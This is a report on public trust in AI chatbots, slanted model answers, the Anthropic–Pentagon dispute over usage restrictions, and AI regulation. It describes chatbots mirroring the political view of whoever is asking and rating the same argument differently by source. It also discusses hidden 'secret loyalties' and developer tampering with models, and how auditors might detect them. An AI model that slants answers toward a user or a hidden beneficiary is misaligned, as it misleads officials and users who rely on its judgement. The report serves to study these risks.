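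Kwon and colleagues say the threat can be addressed because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. An auditor can test whether a model treats a suspected beneficiary differently from similar people or companies when the questions are otherwise identical. This is still difficult because the auditor must first guess whom to test, and a model may treat a famous politician differently because its training text contained more about that politician.

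Differences in treatment are also common without any secret loyalty. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), a research organisation, compared how leading models responded to matching requests on left-wing and right-wing topics. It found that the models appeared neutral but varied their tone and the amount of help they gave between the two sides. None of the models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, scored well on both measures. CAIS describes this as covert manipulation, but its comparison shows only that the slant exists. To show a secret loyalty, an investigator would also need evidence that someone put the slant there and stood to benefit, such as training records or an engineer's testimony.

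### When officials rely on slanted answers

A slanted answer affects many more people when the user is an official. In April 2025 observers worked out the formula behind the Trump administration's new tariffs and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Germany and Switzerland, describes the case in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* but concedes that nobody can prove the officials got the formula from a chatbot.

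Officials' use of chatbots for ordinary work is better documented. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts and get more ideas. The British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. The government began closing it that autumn, partly because departments could use commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot instead. This gave the companies that make those products a role in drafting policy.

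AlgorithmWatch tested how models respond to the kinds of request an official might write. In one test, the prompt came from a policy analyst who had to answer two emails about regulating AI. In one email, the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, favoured strong regulation. In the other, the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, worried about the burden on business. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with "medium" confidence.

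AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But each email also stated the sender's view, so the model may have been agreeing with that view rather than reacting to the name. A test that changed only the names would show which explanation is right. Either way, a briefing presented to a minister as a summary of the evidence would repeat the minister's own position.

Another test changed only the source of an argument. The model rated the strength of a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, but at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would give the foundation's version the higher rating, because an argument that persuades an opponent may be especially strong. The model judged it implausible that the foundation would make this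 argument, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that the quotation is genuine but has no bearing on the quality of the argument.

These were small-scale tests, and AlgorithmWatch does not estimate how often such reversals happen. Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and sometimes the response included a note that the request assumed a conclusion. The slant came from the wording of the prompts, not from anyone's hidden interest. Still, the tests show that a model's verdict on evidence can change without any obvious error in the text, so an official who only checks facts could miss a planted preference.

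AlgorithmWatch supports advice that officials try several versions of a prompt, which would show whether a verdict depends on the wording. This would be less effective against a preference inside the model, which could slant the answers to every version in the same direction, so an official would also need to ask a different model or a person who knows the subject.

Using one chatbot across a government also removes the protection of having several independent advisers. Suppose five advisers each have a one-in-five chance of misjudging a proposal. If they work independently, all five will be wrong in only one of 3,125 cases (1/5 to the fifth power). If they all pass on the answer of one chatbot with the same error rate, all five will be wrong one time in five, and the minister will see a unanimous recommendation.

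To find out whether a chatbot's slant had influenced an official's decision, researchers would need the official's prompts, which governments rarely release. *New Scientist* obtained a short list of prompts that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had given ChatGPT, but the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

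## What surveys show about trust in developers and regulators

Most people cannot check whether a chatbot's answers are slanted or who reads their conversations, so they have to rely on the companies that run chatbots and the governments that regulate those companies. In surveys, most Americans express little confidence in either, even as more of them use chatbots.

### Use and confidence in the United States

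The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about both in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 adults, weighted to represent the country. About half (49%) use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys, but the polling company Morning Consult found similar growth, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026 (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*).

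In Pew's survey, 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common use, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Smaller shares of adults use them for medical advice (20%) or emotional support (10%), which leaves sensitive records, and 13% get news from them.

Pew also found that 71% of adults expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expect it to become more secure. 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The figures for each party, which include independents who lean towards it, changed a lot in two years.

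| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one. Between the two surveys, Democrats lost a lot of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained some, so the question partly measures how people feel about the party in power. Those feelings do not fully explain the lack of confidence, since 54% of Democrats lacked it under Biden and 61% of Republicans lacked it under Trump.

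The overall figure for companies stayed the same because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. The election did not change who ran the companies, but Democrats may have come to associate them with the administration, though Pew's figures don't show people's reasons.

Much of the distrust of government may have little to do with AI. Bentley University found that 74% of Americans do not trust the federal government to act in society's interest, up from 69% a year earlier. People who distrust the government on taxes and health care will probably distrust it on chatbots too.

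Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

### How the wording changes the answer

A regulator can be honest but lack the staff to understand a language model, or be skilled but too close to the industry. A survey question about regulating AI "effectively" mostly measures trust in competence. The word "responsibly" also covers motives, and a question about whether a company will "do what is right" mainly measures trust in its honesty.

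Two polls from the spring of 2025 produced different estimates of how many Americans trust the government to regulate AI. Pew found that 44% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, while Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives both figures. The wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because the two organisations also recruit people differently. But a politician could cite either number as the share of Americans who trust the government on AI.

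A change of wording can reverse which of two institutions people trust more. In late 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 15% chose AI companies and 20% chose the federal government (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to *use* AI responsibly. Laughlin subtracts the share who said an institution could not be trusted from the share who said it could. AI companies scored −14, above the federal government at −28.

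These results are compatible, because a person can think that companies handle AI more carefully than federal agencies do and still not want companies to set the rules. Morning Consult also asked about the government as a user of AI, which could bring to mind police or a spy agency, while Anthropic asked about it as a decision-maker. People who worry about government surveillance have good reason to answer the two questions differently.

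Wording also affects figures on use. In the week before Pew's survey, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used "artificial intelligence", 14 points more than Pew's figure for chatbots. Someone who once tried an AI photo editor would count in YouGov's figure but not necessarily in Pew's.

The level of distrust in a survey does not measure actual abuse, however the question is worded. People cannot report surveillance they do not know about, and the millions of phone users covered by Mali's Lakana 360 had no obvious way of noticing it. User satisfaction does not prove good conduct either, since people in the e-book experiment liked the chatbots that were steering them. Distrust can also grow without companies changing what they do. Average trust in leading AI brands has fallen since October 2025, and Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with headlines about layoffs, deepfakes,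 and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots.

### Trust in other countries

Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly in an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Only 31% did, compared with an average of 54% across all the countries. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were just above the United States, and Britain, Canada and France were at about 40%. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand.

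Companies scored slightly lower than governments. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 48% of respondents trust that companies using AI will keep their data safe. The average was 47% a year later, but Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports only 37% for Britain.

In a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center (2025), a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government (44%). Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of it, and Greeks and Italians among the least.

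High trust does not show that a country regulates AI well. Where the state controls the press, people hear less about official abuses, and some may hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. Online surveys can also miss poorer and rural people. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, the Nigerian participants were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall. The survey found that over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regularly used AI at work. Trust in AI at work was similarly high in those countries, but between 40% and 48% in most of Europe and North America.

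General trust in government also varies a good deal within countries. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 40% of people in its member countries, most of them rich democracies, have high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% have little or none. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) finds that people's optimism about governments' own use of AI was more closely linked to their personal trust in public institutions than to whether they lived in a high-trust country. More people expected AI to make public services better and more efficient than expected it to be fair, transparent and protective of their data.

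### Chatbots, their makers and politicians

Do people trust a chatbot more than the company behind it? Two international surveys give opposite answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries how trustworthy they found chatbots and various professions. Only 23% rated chatbots trustworthy, compared with 31% for tech entrepreneurs. In the United States, 22% rated tech entrepreneurs trustworthy and 38% rated them untrustworthy.

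CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants rated chatbots on whether they would act in people's best interests, but companies on whether they would do what is right. These answers are hard to compare because someone might think a company behaves properly towards its shareholders and the law without putting its users first. Ipsos asked about chatbots as a group, and more than a third of people rated them neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

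CIP's participants also seem to use chatbots far more than most people. Two-thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month, while only one in ten American adults in Pew's survey did so at all. CIP describes its samples as representative, but people joined through an online platform that uses AI. CIP's results are probably better evidence about keen users than about the public, and Ipsos's results are probably better evidence about chatbots' general reputation.

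Both surveys found low trust in politicians. Ipsos found that 13% of people considered them trustworthy, the lowest score of any group. In France they scored 8%, compared with 15% for AI agents, according to Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026). Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in CIP's research, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

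When CIP asked people to compare AI directly with their government representatives, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them. That is a large minority, and these people could be easy to influence for anyone who secretly controlled their chatbot. CIP's summary claims that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their representatives, but its figures don't show that, since someone who trusts a chatbot may trust a politician just as much.

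### Why use rises while trust stays low

Users and sceptics are to some extent different people, which explains part of the puzzle. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll in which 46% of people who use AI trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Morning Consult's average trust in leading AI brands also rose along with use until October 2025. It later fell, but in April 2026 it was still higher than at the start of the series.

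Many people use chatbots despite worrying about the security of their data. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected their data to become less secure, and 51% did not use chatbots. Even if every non-user shared this worry, the 71% would still include 20% of adults who do use chatbots, which is at least two in five users.

Usefulness is the best-supported explanation for why people use chatbots from companies they don't trust. A person can value a quick summary of a lease without trusting the company that stores it. Pew found that 30% of adults think chatbots help their productivity and 5% think they hurt it, while 28% think chatbots help them feel well informed and 5% think the opposite. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so around 60% of users see a benefit to their productivity.

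A lack of alternatives explains less. Some people have limited choice. Three-quarters of the employees in CIP's survey said their employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 60% of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. But half of American adults do not use chatbots. Judging by Anthropic's survey, only about a quarter of Americans would have felt significant disruption in late 2025 if AI had become unavailable the next day. That share may have grown since, and it was probably higher among people who used AI at work.

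Evidence is mixed on whether people see AI as a personal risk. In a Pew survey, 40% of Americans said AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be negative, but only 31% said this about its effect on them. Morning Consult similarly found that people expected AI to help their daily lives but harm privacy and democracy. However, when Pew asked about the security of people's own information, most expected AI to make it worse.

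People who worry about AI may still see little point in giving up chatbots. The survey question was about the increased use of AI in general, and someone who deletes ChatGPT cannot stop a bank, an employer or a ministry from using AI on their records. Avoiding chatbots would inconvenience them every day and remove only part of the risk. No survey here tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with heavy use alongside widespread worry.

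Surveillance is a common worry but not the main one. In Morning Consult's survey, 30% of Americans agreed that AI companies' products "have been or will be used for mass surveillance", and 33% agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data. More people agreed that AI threatens jobs (38%) or has spread misinformation (39%). Surveillance was also among the more common fears in Anthropic's survey, though fewer than half of Americans worried about it. Morning Consult's list of 16 criticisms did not mention chatbots giving secretly slanted answers, so its survey does not measure how many people worry that a developer or deployer will manipulate them.

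### Support for independent checks

Few Americans conclude from distrust of companies and government that nobody should regulate AI. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least half therefore want government involvement without trusting the federal government to decide.

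In the Gallup poll, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% the companies. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so many who chose independent experts may also have wanted government testing. Views were more evenly divided on who should write the rules: 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. Only 16% would let each company make its own rules.

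Anthropic's survey shows the same pattern, but less strongly. Independent experts were by far the most trusted group to make decisions about AI, but only 43% of respondents trusted them to do so. When people had to choose the three measures most likely to keep AI in humanity's interest, 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power, fewer than picked making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). Outside inspection therefore has broad support when people can choose several options, but it is not most people's first priority. The phrase "independent experts" is also appealing without specifying who appoints the experts, who pays them or what they may see.

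The preference for liability may reflect greater trust in judges than in politicians. In the OECD's survey, people generally trusted the courts, the police and the civil service significantly more than the national government. Americans may not have had courts in mind when they answered Anthropic's question, but someone can consistently distrust politicians and want judges to be able to punish companies.

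Anthropic used the results to promote its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing, so it has an interest in the subject. But its finding that companies like itself are the least trusted institution is unflattering, and a Gallup survey conducted without Anthropic's involvement found strong support for independent testing.

In the Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Respondents were not asked which rules they had in mind. Opinion was more divided in a survey across all 50 US states, described by Stanford HAI, in which 41% feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In the 47-country survey with KPMG, which included the United States, 87% wanted stronger laws against AI-generated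 misinformation, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

Surveys find broad support for disclosure. Across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, 79% said that companies should have to disclose when their products and services use AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans think businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76% wanted companies to tell customers when AI makes decisions about them. But these questions are about whether companies reveal that they use AI. A tenant who already knows she is talking to a chatbot on her landlord's website would also need to know what the landlord has told it to leave out, and pollsters have rarely asked about that.

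## Limits set by the companies that supply the models

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, but the companies do so anyway whenever they choose which customers to serve and which uses to forbid. A supplier's refusal can stop a powerful customer before any harm occurs, but most of its other checks work only if it can see what the customer is doing.

### Five checks and what they need

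A usage policy deters customers who want to stay within the rules and gives the company grounds to act against those who break them. Contract terms can loosen or tighten the policy for a single customer. They work only if the company learns of a breach and is willing to risk losing the customer.

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even where the developer can't see the conversations. But the model has to recognise what a request is for, and Claude often failed to do so when Iranian units asked it for ordinary-looking code. Companies also scan conversations with software, and investigators follow up the alerts. This can reveal a pattern across many innocent-looking requests, provided the company can read them. A company can ban users only from a service it controls, and they can still move to other models, as several did.

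Classified systems remove much of a supplier's control over how its models are used. Judge Rita Lin describes an example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a group of Claude models for national security work, and Anthropic has no access to them after supplying them.

| Check | What it can stop | What it needs | On the Pentagon's systems |
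|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Misuse by customers who want to comply | Clear rules | Fewer restrictions than the commercial policy |
| Contract terms | Uses the customer has agreed to give up | Knowledge of breaches and the will to enforce | Binding, but Anthropic cannot see a breach |
| Trained refusals | Requests the model recognises as harmful | A model that understands the purpose | Still present, in models tailored to these users |
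| Detection | Patterns of misuse across many requests | Access to conversations | Software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Account ban | Further use of the company's service | Control of the service | Anthropic cannot turn off a model already in use |

If an analyst used Claude Gov to sort the messages of a million Americans, the Pentagon would be breaking its agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. The model's refusals would remain as a limit, but a company can adjust those for a customer too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Disease researchers may have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a company could make similar adjustments for a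 customer with worse reasons.

### Two restrictions that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

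In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

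Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged drafts by email for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also argued their case in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also threatened to treat it as essential to national security by invoking the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to provide Claude without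 the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his order would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even in their civilian business.

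Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the supply-chain risk label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

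### Lin's finding of retaliation

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked one of the designations, along with Trump's and Hegseth's broader orders. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and made the injunction permanent.

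To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

The government argued that its concern was the refused contract term, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and the department acted only when Anthropic turned down its terms. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the department calling them a security risk. She also pointed out that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement.

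The officials' own words are stronger evidence than the timing, which proves little by itself because 27 February was also the contract deadline. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

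Other facts made the security rationale look like a pretext. Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote this one. On 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model.

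The department's description of the danger also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. Such tampering would resemble the secret loyalties that worry AI researchers, and a government has good reason to guard against them. But any developer could tamper with a model this way, and Lin found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning it. The department also tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

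Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She also found that the law Hegseth cited covers sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier by lawful means. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

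### The appeals court's opposite result

The second case, which concerned Hegseth's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

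On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems created a security risk covered by the Act. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

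Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This argument is better than the claim about remote access, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse an unusual request at a bad moment, and no test can cover every request. But the argument also applies to other developers' models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Lin used the same phrase to argue the opposite, that Claude was no riskier than any other black box.

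Treating a refusal as evidence of a supply chain risk would give a company that wants military contracts a strong reason to train its models to refuse less. That could weaken trained refusals as a check. Of the five checks, only trained refusals can still stop a request inside a classified system without the customer's cooperation.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed separate decisions under separate laws. Anthropic (2026) stressed this difference in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The government later cited it to argue that Lin's ruling should not affect the Washington case, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

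| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Practical result | No government-wide ban and no ban on commercial dealings | Department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

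The difference in definitions explains part of the split, since a stubborn but friendly supplier fits much more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because the courts were considering much the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because the company refused a term it considered essential. Both judgments can remain in force because they apply to different orders.

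On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The technology trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, thinks the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

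By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's final ruling.

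### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand for "any lawful use". At the February meeting he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the concerns Anthropic was raising. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its own. By June the department was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across its classified networks.

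Lin does not set out the rivals' contracts, but notes that OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which *The Information* published. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a competitor and had just won the business.

Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, a technical layer can block a request that nobody at the company sees. But it may not detect surveillance that a customer has split into small tasks. A request to summarise 50 social media posts looks the same whether it is the whole job or the first of 10,000 batches. A layer that blocked lawful requests could also conflict with a contract that permits any lawful use.

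An "any lawful use" clause could also conflict with OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec excludes mass surveillance in every deployment, which would include military ones. The clause is compatible with that rule only if the contract makes an exception for mass surveillance, or if OpenAI does not count lawful data analysis as mass surveillance. In the second case, the rule would add little to existing law.

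### Why lawful surveillance can still cover everyone

American law mostly limits how the government obtains information, and is less strict about what it does with information it already has. Police need no warrant to read public posts, for example. Some agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy location data from commercial brokers either, because a purchase is not a search. The Supreme Court's rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned records that police had demanded from companies, so they did not settle whether the government may buy similar records.

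Suppose an agency buys location data from 100,000 phones and has Claude match it with public posts, property records and voter rolls. Within days, the model could write a profile of each owner that covers their church, doctor, friends and attendance at protests. An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about 50 years of full-time work. Each source might be lawful to use, yet many people would call the result mass surveillance.

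Amodei made this argument to the department in the negotiations. He wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Lin notes that Michael asked Anthropic in an email to trust the department and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. But trusting the current officials offers no protection once others replace them. However, "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning, and an analyst tracing a foreign spy's contacts might not know how many Americans' records the contract let her search. Courts interpret statutes, but the meaning of a contract term may depend on a negotiation with the supplier.

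### An elected government and an unelected supplier

Voters can replace the president they elected, but not Amodei. Katsas wrote that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". If suppliers could overrule them, military policy would depend on the opinions of a few executives, whose successors might have worse ones. A company could refuse to help defend an ally because it had investments in the attacking country.

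The objection is strongest when the military already depends on a model. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack could not reasonably wait for a technology company's approval. Anthropic says it never objected to particular military operations, and the evidence before Lin showed no attempt to control operations beyond the usage policy.

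But a company that refuses to supply a service does not control the customer, who is still free to look for another supplier. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and offered to help it switch. People and companies can reasonably refuse to take part in something they consider wrong, even if it is legal, and such refusals matter most when the law has fallen behind the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

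Both positions allow the department to end its contract with Anthropic and buy elsewhere. They conflict over whether it may also punish the company. If suppliers can lose other customers as well as the contract by refusing, few will refuse. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic against the widest penalties, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the department can still exclude a supplier from its contractors' defence work as well as from its own systems.

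The dispute also shows that one supplier's refusal can achieve little on its own. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the Pentagon replaced most of the company's technology within months. The refusal drew public attention to the gaps in surveillance law, but it could not prevent the Pentagon from analyzing purchased data with another company's model.

### When the company changes its own rules

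The supplier is powerful too, and it can relax its rules without asking the people they protect. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers before the dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In private negotiations, the company then offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, it was also willing to consider exceptions to the last two. An exception might be sensible in an emergency, but the people under surveillance would have no say in it and might never learn of it.

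Anthropic's restriction also protected only Americans. The same policy allowed some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the ban on mass surveillance would not have protected a journalist in Berlin or a student in Lagos. A company that wants to keep selling to one government has an incentive to prohibit only the uses that government's own citizens will object to.

Commercial pressure could weaken these restrictions further. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its future shareholders may care more about lost military revenue than its founders did. A company could also keep the wording of a restriction but narrow its meaning, for example by deciding that "surveillance" does not include analyzing data someone else collected. Outsiders would struggle to notice either change, because they cannot read most of the contracts or see how the customer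 uses the model.

None of the five checks restrains the developer. Anthropic can ban a ministry that uses Claude to profile dissidents, but if Anthropic's executives wanted to search users' conversations for critics of the company, they would control the investigators, the logs and the power to ban accounts.

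## Laws and regulators

If an AI developer's leaders wanted to misuse its chatbot, only someone outside the company could stop them. Several laws could apply, though most restrict companies more than governments.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What an enforcer must prove | Who enforces it | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Developers and deployers, including public bodies | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | Military, defence and national security |
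| EU duty to disclose a chatbot | Developers | Users did not know they were talking to an AI, and it was not obvious | The same | Some systems for detecting crime |
| Top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act | ChatGPT, from January 2027 | Failure to assess or reduce risks to society | European Commission | Services with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Nothing, since states only report on their compliance | A conference of those states | National defence and, in part, national security |
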